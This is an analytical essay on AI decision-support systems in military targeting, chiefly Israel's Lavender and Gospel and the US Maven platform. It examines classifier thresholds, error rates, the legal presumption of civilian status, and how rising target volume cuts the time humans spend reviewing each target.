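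Lowering the threshold adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. In an invented example, a system first flags 20,000 people, of whom 90 percent are fighters. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 more, of whom only 60 percent are fighters. The list now has 37,000 names, but its precision has dropped to 76 percent and the number of wrong flags has risen from 2,000 to 8,800. A commander who still relied on the original 90 percent figure would expect only 3,700 wrong flags.

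Widening the definition of a fighter also lengthens the list, but it can hide the loss of precision. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began flagging police officers and civil defence staff, who in his view posed little danger to soldiers. If the definition covers police officers, reviewers will count them as correct flags. The recorded error rate can then stay at 10 percent, or even fall, while the list grows to include more people who belong to no armed group.

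Commanders also chose how many civilians a strike could kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. According to B., the limit dropped to five after a week, which made it hard to bomb a house when the whole family was home, and the army later raised it again.

A soldier described another such limit to the Post. His unit estimated how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast. The software showed a building in green if no more than 25 percent of its residents seemed to be there, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat.

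Senior commanders making these choices did not always know whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst, because intelligence reports did not indicate which, former officials told the Post. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang. For example, it could not distinguish conversations about fruit from those in which Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb.

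Some officers defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another of Abraham's sources argued that in a war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so only senior commanders justified an intelligence officer's time. Time was short, but the army gained little from each strike on a junior militant. One officer called them "garbage targets", and sources said the army used unguided bombs on them because guided ones were too expensive. An army loses less by missing a junior fighter than by missing a brigade commander, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before bombing the junior fighter's home.

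It is unclear how long the loosest rules lasted. An officer called E. told Abraham that the army bombed junior militants on a mass scale only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. This is hard to reconcile with the other testimony. The army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and one source said that the number of people being tracked grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

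### The dispute over 20 seconds

The most quoted figure about Lavender is that officers spent 20 seconds on each target. It comes from B. alone, who was describing his own work at one stage of the process. He checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The assessment of expected civilian deaths came later. The check could not catch the error B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

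The Post reported a much wider range, from three minutes to five hours, for vetting a recommendation. Its sources also said the military had relaxed its rules. It had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In the Gaza division, poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

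Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) address the dispute in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to advice from algorithms. They consider the reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Post's article for this.

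That article supports their point about commanders, but it doesn't rule out reviews that lasted only seconds. B.'s routine was not universal if some analysts took at least three minutes, but the Post's sources also describe periods when it was enough for the target to be male, the same check B. said took him 20 seconds. Both explanations can be true, because an officer can approve a name in seconds if his commanders have already decided that 90 percent is good enough.

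The number of names alone did not force officers to work that fast either. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock, according to the Post. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or about 20 hours per soldier. Spending five hours on each name would have taken more than 600 hours per soldier, and the soldiers had other work, including work on the Gospel's recommendations. Even so, they could probably have done more than check whether the target was a man.

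### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF denies that software decides who is a target. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. IDF (2024), a longer account on the military's website, describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should investigate. Under the military's rules, the analyst must examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected civilian harm of that particular attack.

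The Israeli military probably does try to predict who is a militant, despite the claim that it does not. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Abraham quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and as stressing that people make the final decisions. Three people familiar with Lavender separately told the Post that it estimates how likely each person is to belong to a militant group.

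The IDF may well be describing its rules accurately, but the rules don't show what officers did in October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) focuses on whether analysts vetted the names after the machine's initial screening. It argues that a list of 37,000 people could have been a useful starting point if there had been enough analysts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify +972's reporting without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to speed taking priority over accuracy.

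People on opposite sides of the argument agree that human choices mattered most. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions about Israel's use of AI. The National (2024) quotes him as saying that if things were going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch makes nearly the same point, but as an accusation, in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. He calls the technology problematic but adds that how the military uses it is a matter of human decisions.

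### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on internal company information, that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its pre-war level (Fortune, 2025). This shows how quickly the military's reliance on AI grew, but not how many targets the software produced or what threshold officers applied.

The main new evidence in 2026 was testimony in *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham and the film-maker Rachel Szor released in September and named after the army's acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many as spoke for the Lavender article. The film is not an independent check on the article, because Abraham made both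 and the film also uses earlier reporting. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. If they are right, stricter orders would have prevented more of it than better software.

Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock reached a related conclusion in a June 2026 paper, arguing that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. Their description of Lavender's data relies on the journalists' investigations, so the paper adds more legal and technical analysis than new evidence.

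The IDF responded to the film on 1 October, calling it riddled with factual errors, Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The IDF denied that it had let AI select targets, approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignored the results of its strikes. On 19 October it updated its own account of Lavender and the Gospel. The account gives no threshold, error rate or review time for either system.

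## The charge that these systems presume a threat

Several scholars think that building a system to predict threats presumes there are threats to find, so that a person's innocence has to be proved. They put some of the blame on Lavender's software, even though the officers who used it could raise or lower its threshold, which suggests that the problem was their orders. This charge, the *threat presumption*, is partly statistical and partly political, and the people who make it don't always distinguish the two.

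### Prediction as an alibi

In the fullest version, Anthony Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, connects targeting software to pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks before its enemy can. President George W. Bush defended that doctrine in 2002 by warning that if the United States waited for threats to materialise fully, "we will have waited too long". A government that thinks this way needs predictions, and machine learning supplies them. Downey doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to roughly this:

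1. A targeting model learns patterns from past violence and past suspects, and projects them onto other people.
2. Because the model exists to turn data into targets, it will produce some whether or not a real threat is present.
3. The people who review its output tend to defer to it, especially when they are short of time.
4. When they do intervene, they tend to widen the definition of a target, in line with what their government wants.
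5. The human in the loop therefore does little to restrain the killing, and mainly provides an alibi for it.

Downey calls the model's built-in push towards a target *operational agency*. He borrows from the geographer Louise Amoore, who compares an algorithm to an aperture that takes in a mass of drone video, discards most of it and produces a single result someone can act on. The term means only that the procedure is designed to end in a recommendation, not that the software has intentions.

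Such a model can produce threats where none exist, but this has little to do with projecting the past forward. Any system that sometimes flags civilians will flag some even in a city with no fighters, and a quota of names has the same effect. A weather model also projects the past forward, yet in a dry country it forecasts no rain on most days.

Downey's discussion of automation bias goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied wartime radar operators. In 1948 Mackworth reported that people watching a clock for irregular movements of its single hand missed more of them the longer they watched. That is good evidence that people get worse at spotting rare events over a long shift, but Mackworth's observers had no machine's advice to defer to. A reviewer in a targeting cell approves or rejects a name the machine has suggested, so experiments on people who receive such advice are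 a better guide.

Downey's evidence on thresholds comes mainly from Israeli officers. One is Abraham's source B., who described lowering the threshold when targets ran short. Another, Colonel Yoav, said of the Gaza war of May 2021 that the military's platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases" and that his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days. An edge case is an input at the limits of what the designers planned for. Downey suspects that the updates added such cases to the target list, but the quotation is equally consistent with updates that kept them off it.

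The alibi gives the military two defences. If a strike kills a family, officials can describe the wrong prediction as an unintended mechanical error. If critics object that a machine chose the target, officials can answer that a person approved it. The Israeli military's replies about Gaza rely heavily on that approval. In November 2023, according to the machine translation that Downey uses, it described the Gospel's goal as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the human's identification. This might mean that developers correct the software until it agrees with good analysts, or that an analyst who disagrees with the software is treated as a problem.

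The idea of an alibi is hard to reconcile with operational agency, because an alibi protects the person responsible. If ministers and officers set the threshold to suit a political aim, they drove the push for more targets, and the algorithm was their instrument. Downey never quite decides between the two ideas. Much of his case that politics is built into the code consists of questions, and his firmer evidence concerns organisations. One example is a staffing decision in 2021, when the Israeli military set up a centre to supply hundreds of new targets, which would let it "continue to fight as long as it needs to".

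### What better accuracy would leave untouched

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, rejects the idea that a weapon is a neutral tool whose user stays in charge, so she would worry even about well-meaning officers. She argues that people reason automatically when they can, and are more likely to do so when a computer suggests an answer. They also cannot judge a recommendation without some understanding of how the system reached it. A predictive system presents its output as something to act on, which creates urgency, "prompting the human toward action rather than deliberation". *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) makes a similar claim about turning life into data in general, calling it "biased towards action".

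Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might reduce the deference, but argues that frequent software updates stop operators from building up a reliable picture of how the system behaves. Colonel Yoav's figure of 150 updates in ten days gives her argument some support. That is about one update every hour and a half, which is a lot for an operator to keep up with, even spread over several systems.

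Her point about speed applies less well to target lists. One of her examples is Phalanx, an automated gun that completes its missions within a few seconds, which leaves no time to deliberate. Officers reviewing a list of suspected militants face no such deadline, so if they rushed, the pressure came from a person rather than the machine.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, objects even to systems that work, because they could make killing a systematic process of classifying people and optimising their elimination. It draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued in 1973 that moral restraint weakens when an authority approves the violence, when the work becomes routine, and when the killers stop seeing the victims as human. A computer can act as the authority, because operators who don't understand its reasoning assume it is better than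 their own. It also divides the work into small technical tasks that don't feel like decisions to kill.

B.'s remarks to Abraham fit this account, though he meant them in the software's favour. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, he said, whereas the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." Defenders of autonomous weapons similarly argue that machines would spare civilians from soldiers' rage. Renic and Schwarz answer that rage is only one source of atrocity, and that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. They add that they don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

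Renic and Schwarz's most distinctive argument is about mercy. A soldier about to shoot a man may notice something and hold his fire, which an autonomous weapon cannot do. This argument is much weaker for decision-support systems, because a person can still refuse. The points about authority and routine still apply, and Schwarz has since extended them to Lavender and the Gospel. Tank's *Elke Schwarz* concedes that these are not autonomous weapons but holds that they "marginalise human agency" by fitting people into an accelerated chain of action. Renic has meanwhile turned to the decision to use force at all. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) grants that human leaders have a dismal record of predicting victory, but fears that software will draw attention to what it can count and away from what a war is for.

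The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that officials who call a weapon accurate conflate hitting the designated target with choosing a legitimate one. Better guidance helps a weapon hit its target but doesn't help anyone choose a legitimate target. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American and allied air strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The bureau could identify only 52 of them, or 1.6 percent, as high-profile targets. It classed 534 as civilians, 190 as children, and the remaining 2,565 as "other".

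Many of the people classed as "other" may have been minor fighters. But if outsiders cannot establish who three-quarters of the dead were, they cannot check a claim that the targeting was accurate.

Suchman's clearest case of a built-in presumption is activity-based intelligence, which the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency promoted in 2013. A defence contractor explained in a presentation that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Analysts learn what normal movement looks like in an area and then search for departures from it. In a war, people drive at night, leave home suddenly and gather for funerals, so a method that treats abnormal behaviour as a first sign of hostility will find many such signs. Suchman also asks what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from early coverage of Project Maven. If annotators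 put that label on training images, they have already decided that the truck belongs to ISIS.

The charge that these systems presume a threat is only partly a complaint about false positives. Even if a model's flags were right 99 times in 100, Suchman would want to know who had defined "right". Schwarz would expect reviewers to check even less than before, and she and Renic would still object to killing people by category. Downey would ask what the government wanted the list for.

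### What the law does with doubt

The law of armed conflict requires the opposite presumption. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether he is one. Under Article 52(3), they must presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using normally civilian objects, such as houses, schools and places of worship, for military action.

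Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law, which binds all states, contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision dropped that position and instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still act on incomplete information, but some of it must point to a military objective. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, which placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and required careful verification in cases of doubt.

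These rules apply to attacks, not to flagging people for review. Analysts can investigate someone with a 10 percent chance of being a fighter without violating the presumption of civilian status. The low threshold becomes a legal problem when the army attacks someone on the list without anyone resolving the doubt about that person's status. An army can therefore obey the law while using a system that presumes a threat in the critics' sense.

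If the model is well calibrated, a score of 90 percent means that nine out of ten people with the same pattern are fighters. It does not measure the legal doubt about any one of them, partly because it does not show what analysts could still find out. One man may score 90 because of two phone contacts, and another after weeks of surveillance that turned up mixed evidence. A day of watching the first man's house might settle the question, and Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The score also does not reflect facts outside the training labels, such as whether a militant has surrendered, which would make attacking him unlawful whatever his score.

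A source who used Lavender told Abraham that even if you don't know that the machine is right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine". An officer who reasons this way can know that one name in ten is wrong and feel no doubt about any of them, but Article 50(1) concerns doubt about the individual person.

No treaty sets a score that would resolve doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and two existing legal standards for that doubt do not translate into a percentage. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applied only to "substantial doubt" and did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

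The threshold formula at least shows what any percentage would imply. A threshold of 99 percent, for example, implies that killing a civilian is 99 times as bad as missing a fighter. A threshold below 50 percent would be very hard to defend, because it would permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. Above 50 percent, the right threshold depends largely on the situation. A soldier under fire has seconds to decide and may have no way to check. A planner considering whether to bomb a junior militant's home usually has longer, and so should require a higher score than a soldier might be excused for acting on.

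### Who decides what to maximise

The most useful reply to the critics comes from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. The paper argues that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their model of a decision as data, prediction, judgement and action. Judgement includes choosing the utility function, the formula for what a system should maximise or minimise. In the threshold formula, people choose how much a miss and a false alarm each count, and the mathematics of prediction does not make a miss count more.

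This is a good answer to the claim that the software itself pushes towards violence, but a weaker one to the rest of the critique. Downey cites the passage as a contrary view, but he could accept it and keep most of his argument, since he also complains that people set the thresholds for political reasons. Schwarz could reply that the official who chose the utility function may be far removed from the officer who has to judge a particular name. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves expect "chronic controversy" and do not promise better wars. In a passage that OODA Loop reprints, they call the overall effect of cheaper prediction on decisions "indeterminate".

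The critics acknowledge that soldiers also presumed threats long before they had AI. Renic and Schwarz describe how American commanders in Vietnam measured success by body count, while their troops treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. They also cite a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Suchman discusses the 2010 killing of 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan, when a network of air and ground forces set out to confirm a threat to American troops and misidentified the people it was watching.

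Lindsay saw an institution do this while serving with a US special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008, a decade before Project Maven. The unit had plenty of information technology for finding alleged insurgents, but Lindsay (2017) reports in *Target Practice* that the targeting process failed to clarify the politics of Anbar province and instead reinforced the outlook of the naval special forces who ran it. They concentrated on raids when working with the local population was arguably more important. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that precision weapons and drones have since created demand for "whole organizational structures devoted to finding targets". Such organisations have reason to keep finding targets whether or not they use a classifier.

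A classifier can identify civilians instead of enemies. If a model divides people into fighters and civilians, a 30 percent chance that someone is a fighter is also a 70 percent chance that he is a civilian, so a developer could display the second number without changing the model. But to recognise civilians well, a model needs evidence of civilian life, such as regular hospital shifts or a daily school run. SKYNET, for example, had no obvious way to register that a frequent traveller was a journalist.

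A model trained on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and never corrected for their true shares, in effect starts by giving everyone a 50 percent chance of being a fighter. This is a presumption of threat that engineers can measure and fix. From that starting point, a pattern of behaviour needs to be only nine times as common among fighters as among civilians to produce a score of 90 percent, whereas it would need to be 291 times as common if the model started from a true share of 3 percent.

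A low starting point still differs from the legal presumption. In a trench where 95 percent of the people are fighters, a well-calibrated model would start at 95 percent, but Article 50(1) would still protect anyone whose status remained in doubt.

### Separating the software from the army

Some of the critics' claims are about software and others are about the people who run it, and they call for different evidence.

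| Claim | Mainly about | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds threats where there are none | Technology | Run it on an area known to contain no fighters and count the flags |
| It cannot register innocence | Technology | Add evidence of civilian life to a record and see whether the score falls |
| Reviewers defer to it | Both | Give reviewers the same cases with and without its recommendation |
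| Commanders lower the threshold to get more targets | Institution | Compare dated threshold settings with orders and target shortages |
| The definition of an enemy is too broad | Institution | Compare the instructions to annotators and reviewers with the legal definition |

A cleaner comparison would put the same software under two commands, or two programs under the same command. If the number of wrongly approved targets changed with the command, the institution would be the main cause, and if it changed with the program, the technology would be. A rough version of the first comparison exists in Gaza. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, the set of people Lavender flagged changed too, and B. mentioned no change of software. This counts in favour of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument.

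Schwarz is right that a tool like Lavender is not neutral, even if every presumption in it came from a person. Without Lavender, analysts would have needed weeks to apply a broader definition, because they would have had to build a case for each new name, and they might have objected along the way. With Lavender, the army could apply the new definition to almost everyone in Gaza by changing a setting. To measure the tool's contribution, researchers would need to know how many names the same analysts would have produced by hand under the same orders.

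## How fast target production shortens human review

Software that finds targets faster also gives people more targets to check. Unless an army adds reviewers at the same rate, reviewers have less time to check each one. This effect is hard to measure in a real war because armed forces often announce how many targets they have struck but seldom say how long anyone spent checking them.

### Minutes per target

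Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 200 hours. If the software recommends 1,000 targets a day, they have 12 minutes for each one. At 5,000 a day, they have 2.4 minutes. The two target volumes match Manson's figures for Maven's daily capacity before and after it used language models, but the staffing numbers are invented.

Twelve minutes may be enough to check a missile launcher in an open field. A building in a city takes longer, because the reviewer may have to find a recent satellite image, compare it with the existing record, work out who uses the building now and estimate how many civilians are nearby. If a proper check takes two hours (also an invented figure), the team can complete only 100 checks a day.

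| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Share that could get a two-hour check | Reviewers needed to give every target two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 100% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 10% | 200 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 2% | 1,000 |

A later deadline does not give reviewers more time per target if new targets keep arriving at the same rate. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how US forces plan daily air missions over a 72-hour cycle and settle the list of targets about 36 hours before the missions begin. A target may spend days in that cycle, but if 1,000 new ones enter it every day, 20 reviewers still have only 12 minutes for each.

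If the software produces 1,000 targets a day and reviewers can properly check 100, the backlog grows by 900 a day and reaches 6,300 within a week. If the army won't slow the software down, it can add reviewers, shorten the check, check only some of the targets, or let targets wait while the information about them goes out of date. Shortening the check is the easiest option because it requires no extra money or announcement.

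### How volume overtakes accuracy

Faster production can lead to more wrong strikes even if the software improves. The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve is

wrong approvals = recommendations × share wrong × share of errors missed

Suppose a slow system recommends 50 targets a day, of which 20 percent are wrong, and its reviewers miss 20 percent of the errors, so they approve two wrong targets a day. A faster system recommends 1,000 targets a day, of which only 10 percent are wrong, but its hurried reviewers miss half of the errors and approve 50 wrong targets a day. These numbers are hypothetical.

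If reviewers approve every correct target, the slow team approves 42 targets a day, of which 4.8 percent are wrong, and the fast team approves 950, of which 5.3 percent are wrong. An officer who tracked only the error rate would see almost no change, although wrong approvals had risen 25-fold, from 2 a day to 50. To get back to 2 a day without cutting volume, the army would need software that was wrong only 0.4 percent of the time, or reviewers who missed only 2 percent of its errors.

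Reviewers probably miss more when they are rushed, because the reasons to attack a target are already on the screen, while the reasons not to may take an hour to find. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, connect this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people tend to judge by the information in front of them and ignore what is missing.

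The faster system also approves 900 correct targets a day, compared with 40 for the slow team. The slow team would need 22.5 days to approve as many, and would approve 45 wrong targets in that time. If the army stopped after those 900, the two systems would do about the same harm. The faster system does much more harm only if the army uses its speed to attack more targets in total.

Speed has another drawback even if the total stays the same. Branka Marijan of the Canadian think tank CIGI warns that faster targeting decisions can make mistakes spread faster (Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*). Suppose someone discovers at the end of the third day that an outdated map caused most of the errors. By then the slow team has approved six wrong targets and the fast team has approved 150.

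### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the platform was central to its targeting.

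Much of the work that disappeared was probably clerical. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes an earlier CSET report that called the manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors", from collecting data to matching munitions. Automating those steps takes no time away from review and may remove some mistakes. But the comparison measures how many people the same output required, not how carefully either group checked its targets. If one in ten of the 2,000 had spent their days questioning proposed targets, those 200 people would have been ten times the size of the whole new team.

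The corps's output was modest at first. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the corps's targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation. If 20 people did this in ten-hour days, they had more than three and a half working hours for each target, including all the other work. Officials told the auditors they believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 targets a day, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. The same team would then again have 2.4 minutes for each target.

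C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, reported in August 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute. It also quoted CSET's description of the "ultimate goal" as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision. Some of those decisions would not be about whether to attack. They would include choosing which gun should fire at an enemy tank, and a computer can safely do most of that calculation.

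Exercises have since moved towards the higher figures. The Army used AI tools to process thousands of targets a day at a recent exercise in Europe, according to Defense Daily's *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise*. It considered the tools necessary because the data were "beyond the human scope". If so, a reviewer cannot check a target by going through the same data and needs separate evidence, such as a new photograph.

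### Strike rates in Iran

In the war against Iran, the United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson told Democracy Now! that this was "not exclusively down to AI". The administration's count reached 11,000 by 31 March, the 32nd day of the war, and Klare reports that it passed 13,000 within the first 38 days. After the first day, the United States therefore averaged about 320 targets a day, about a third of the first day's total.

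These figures are for strikes, and people may have reviewed many more recommendations. But planners could have checked many of the first day's targets before the war began. At two hours per target, the imaginary team of 20 could have prepared 1,000 of them in ten days.

A fairly small staff could also have reviewed the whole campaign. Spending two hours on each of 13,000 targets takes 26,000 hours, or about 68 people working ten hours a day for 38 days. If reviewers had rejected half of all recommendations, they would have had twice as many to check and needed about 137 people. Trained target analysts are scarce, but these numbers are small for a military that had over 50,000 Maven users at the time. The strike rate alone would not have forced reviewers in the Iran campaign to rush.

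Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". But his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also puts the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East at hours, down from weeks, so the "seconds" probably refer to single steps, such as searching data or matching a target with a weapon. The statement does not give the number of people who vetted the targets or the time they took.

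Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview replayed by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming ten-hour days with no days off, by his figures planners spent roughly 90 to 180 hours on each target in 2003 and about four minutes in 2026.

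Sankar's company sells Maven, and his figures are round. Other people may have vetted the targets after the one planner finished. But if the claim is even roughly true, the planner cannot have examined most of the targets closely, so any careful review of those targets must have been done by other people.

Four months after Stanley presented speed as an achievement, another group of witnesses told Congress that it was a danger. They spoke at a hearing on military AI held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses argued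 human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

An approval that takes a few seconds can't involve much checking, which supports the warning in general. To show that reviews were this rushed in Iran, Congress would need the Pentagon's records of how many recommendations each reviewer handled and how many they rejected.

### Where the hurry comes from

Some targets leave little time for review whatever the army does. Amoroso and colleagues call this an inherent scarcity of time, and contrast it with an induced scarcity, in which superiors press people to keep up with a machine. An army can remove induced scarcity by changing its orders.

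A mobile missile launcher is an example of inherent scarcity. Suppose it will drive away in 30 minutes, and a strike takes five minutes to carry out. If analysts need 20 minutes to find the launcher, they have five left to check it. If software finds it in one minute, they have 24. Faster detection therefore gives them more time for review, unless the commander orders the strike as soon as the launcher appears on the screen. The launcher that Ukrainian forces hit after 18 minutes might have escaped during a longer check.

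Amoroso and colleagues doubt that armies will gain much time this way. A machine-learning system can make mistakes that no person would, and its reasoning is hard to follow, so people need extra time to verify its findings. They make this argument about warnings of nuclear attack, where a false alarm could be catastrophic. The argument is weaker for a launcher that a drone can film from several angles, because an analyst can check the footage without understanding the model.

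Most buildings proposed as targets will still be there the next day, so the hurry to approve them has other causes, including the queue of targets awaiting review. A reviewer who spends two hours on one building can see the next 50 waiting, and if the evidence for those gets older in the meantime, even a conscientious reviewer has a reason to finish quickly.

Commanders add to this pressure when they measure output, as +972 Magazine's source in the Israeli targeting division believed they did. Amoroso and colleagues infer that commanders rewarded a higher acceptance rate for the machine's suggestions, which goes a little further than the source did. Still, when the software produces far more names than anyone can investigate, approving more of them is the quickest way to raise output.

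Stanley's statement shows how easily this happens. Stanley cites the number of targets struck and the speed of the process as evidence of Maven's success, then says the question is "not whether it works" but how to expand it to three million users. The statement gives no figure for wrong targets. An official asking Congress for support will of course choose impressive numbers, but lower-ranking officers can see which numbers are considered impressive.

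Fear of blame can also shorten a check. An officer who delays or rejects a target may have to answer for that decision if the target turns out to be a rocket crew that kills soldiers the next day. Amoroso and colleagues make a related point, taken from an essay on the ethics of AI by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that someone who overrides a machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas someone who follows it can blame the machine. This is a plausible account of people's incentives, but it isn't evidence of how officers in a targeting cell behave. Fear of blame could also give officers good reason to slow down, if their army investigated every civilian death and disciplined those who had approved the strike carelessly.

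Finally, speed matters because the enemy can react. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI helps leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". This is a serious advantage against a launcher or an air-defence battery, which can move or fire. It matters less for the 1,450 industrial targets in the White House's tally of strikes on Iran, because a factory can't move. Damaging a factory a day earlier may still be useful, but the army can weigh that benefit against the value of another day of checking.

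These situations also differ legally, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target generally means doing what is practically possible in the circumstances. A few minutes of checking may be all that is feasible for the launcher. But an army that marks 1,000 buildings a day as targets and assigns 20 people to check them has created its own shortage of time, and it would be odd if that excused hasty checks.

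Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza broke this duty. Their conclusion depends on the accuracy of +972 Magazine's reporting, including one officer's account of 20-second checks. They also argue that using a system with a known error rate of about 10 percent means accepting that it will almost certainly lead to hitting people who are not lawful targets. On its own, that argument would condemn any campaign of several thousand strikes, since some mistakes are almost certain at that scale. But an army that knows one in ten of its flags is wrong has a strong reason to spend longer reviewing each one.

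### When automation gives reviewers more time

Supporters of these systems expect them to give people more time to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could take over the tedious parts of planning air missions and free staff for work that requires human judgement. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people.

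They would be right if the number of targets stayed the same. Suppose 20 people working 10-hour days handle 50 targets a day, spending four-fifths of their time collecting data and one-fifth judging the result. Their 200 hours include 40 hours of judgement, or 48 minutes per target. If software takes over all the data collection and the army still handles 50 targets a day, each target can get four hours of judgement, five times as much as before.

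If the army raises output to 250 targets a day, each target gets 48 minutes of review again, and all the time saved has gone into reviewing more targets. Beyond 250, reviewers have less time per target than they had without the software, and at 1,000 they have 12 minutes. Automation therefore gives people more time for hard cases only if the army holds output below its capacity to verify. Software that suggests 5,000 targets would not shorten review if the army sent reviewers only as many as they could properly check and left the rest alone.

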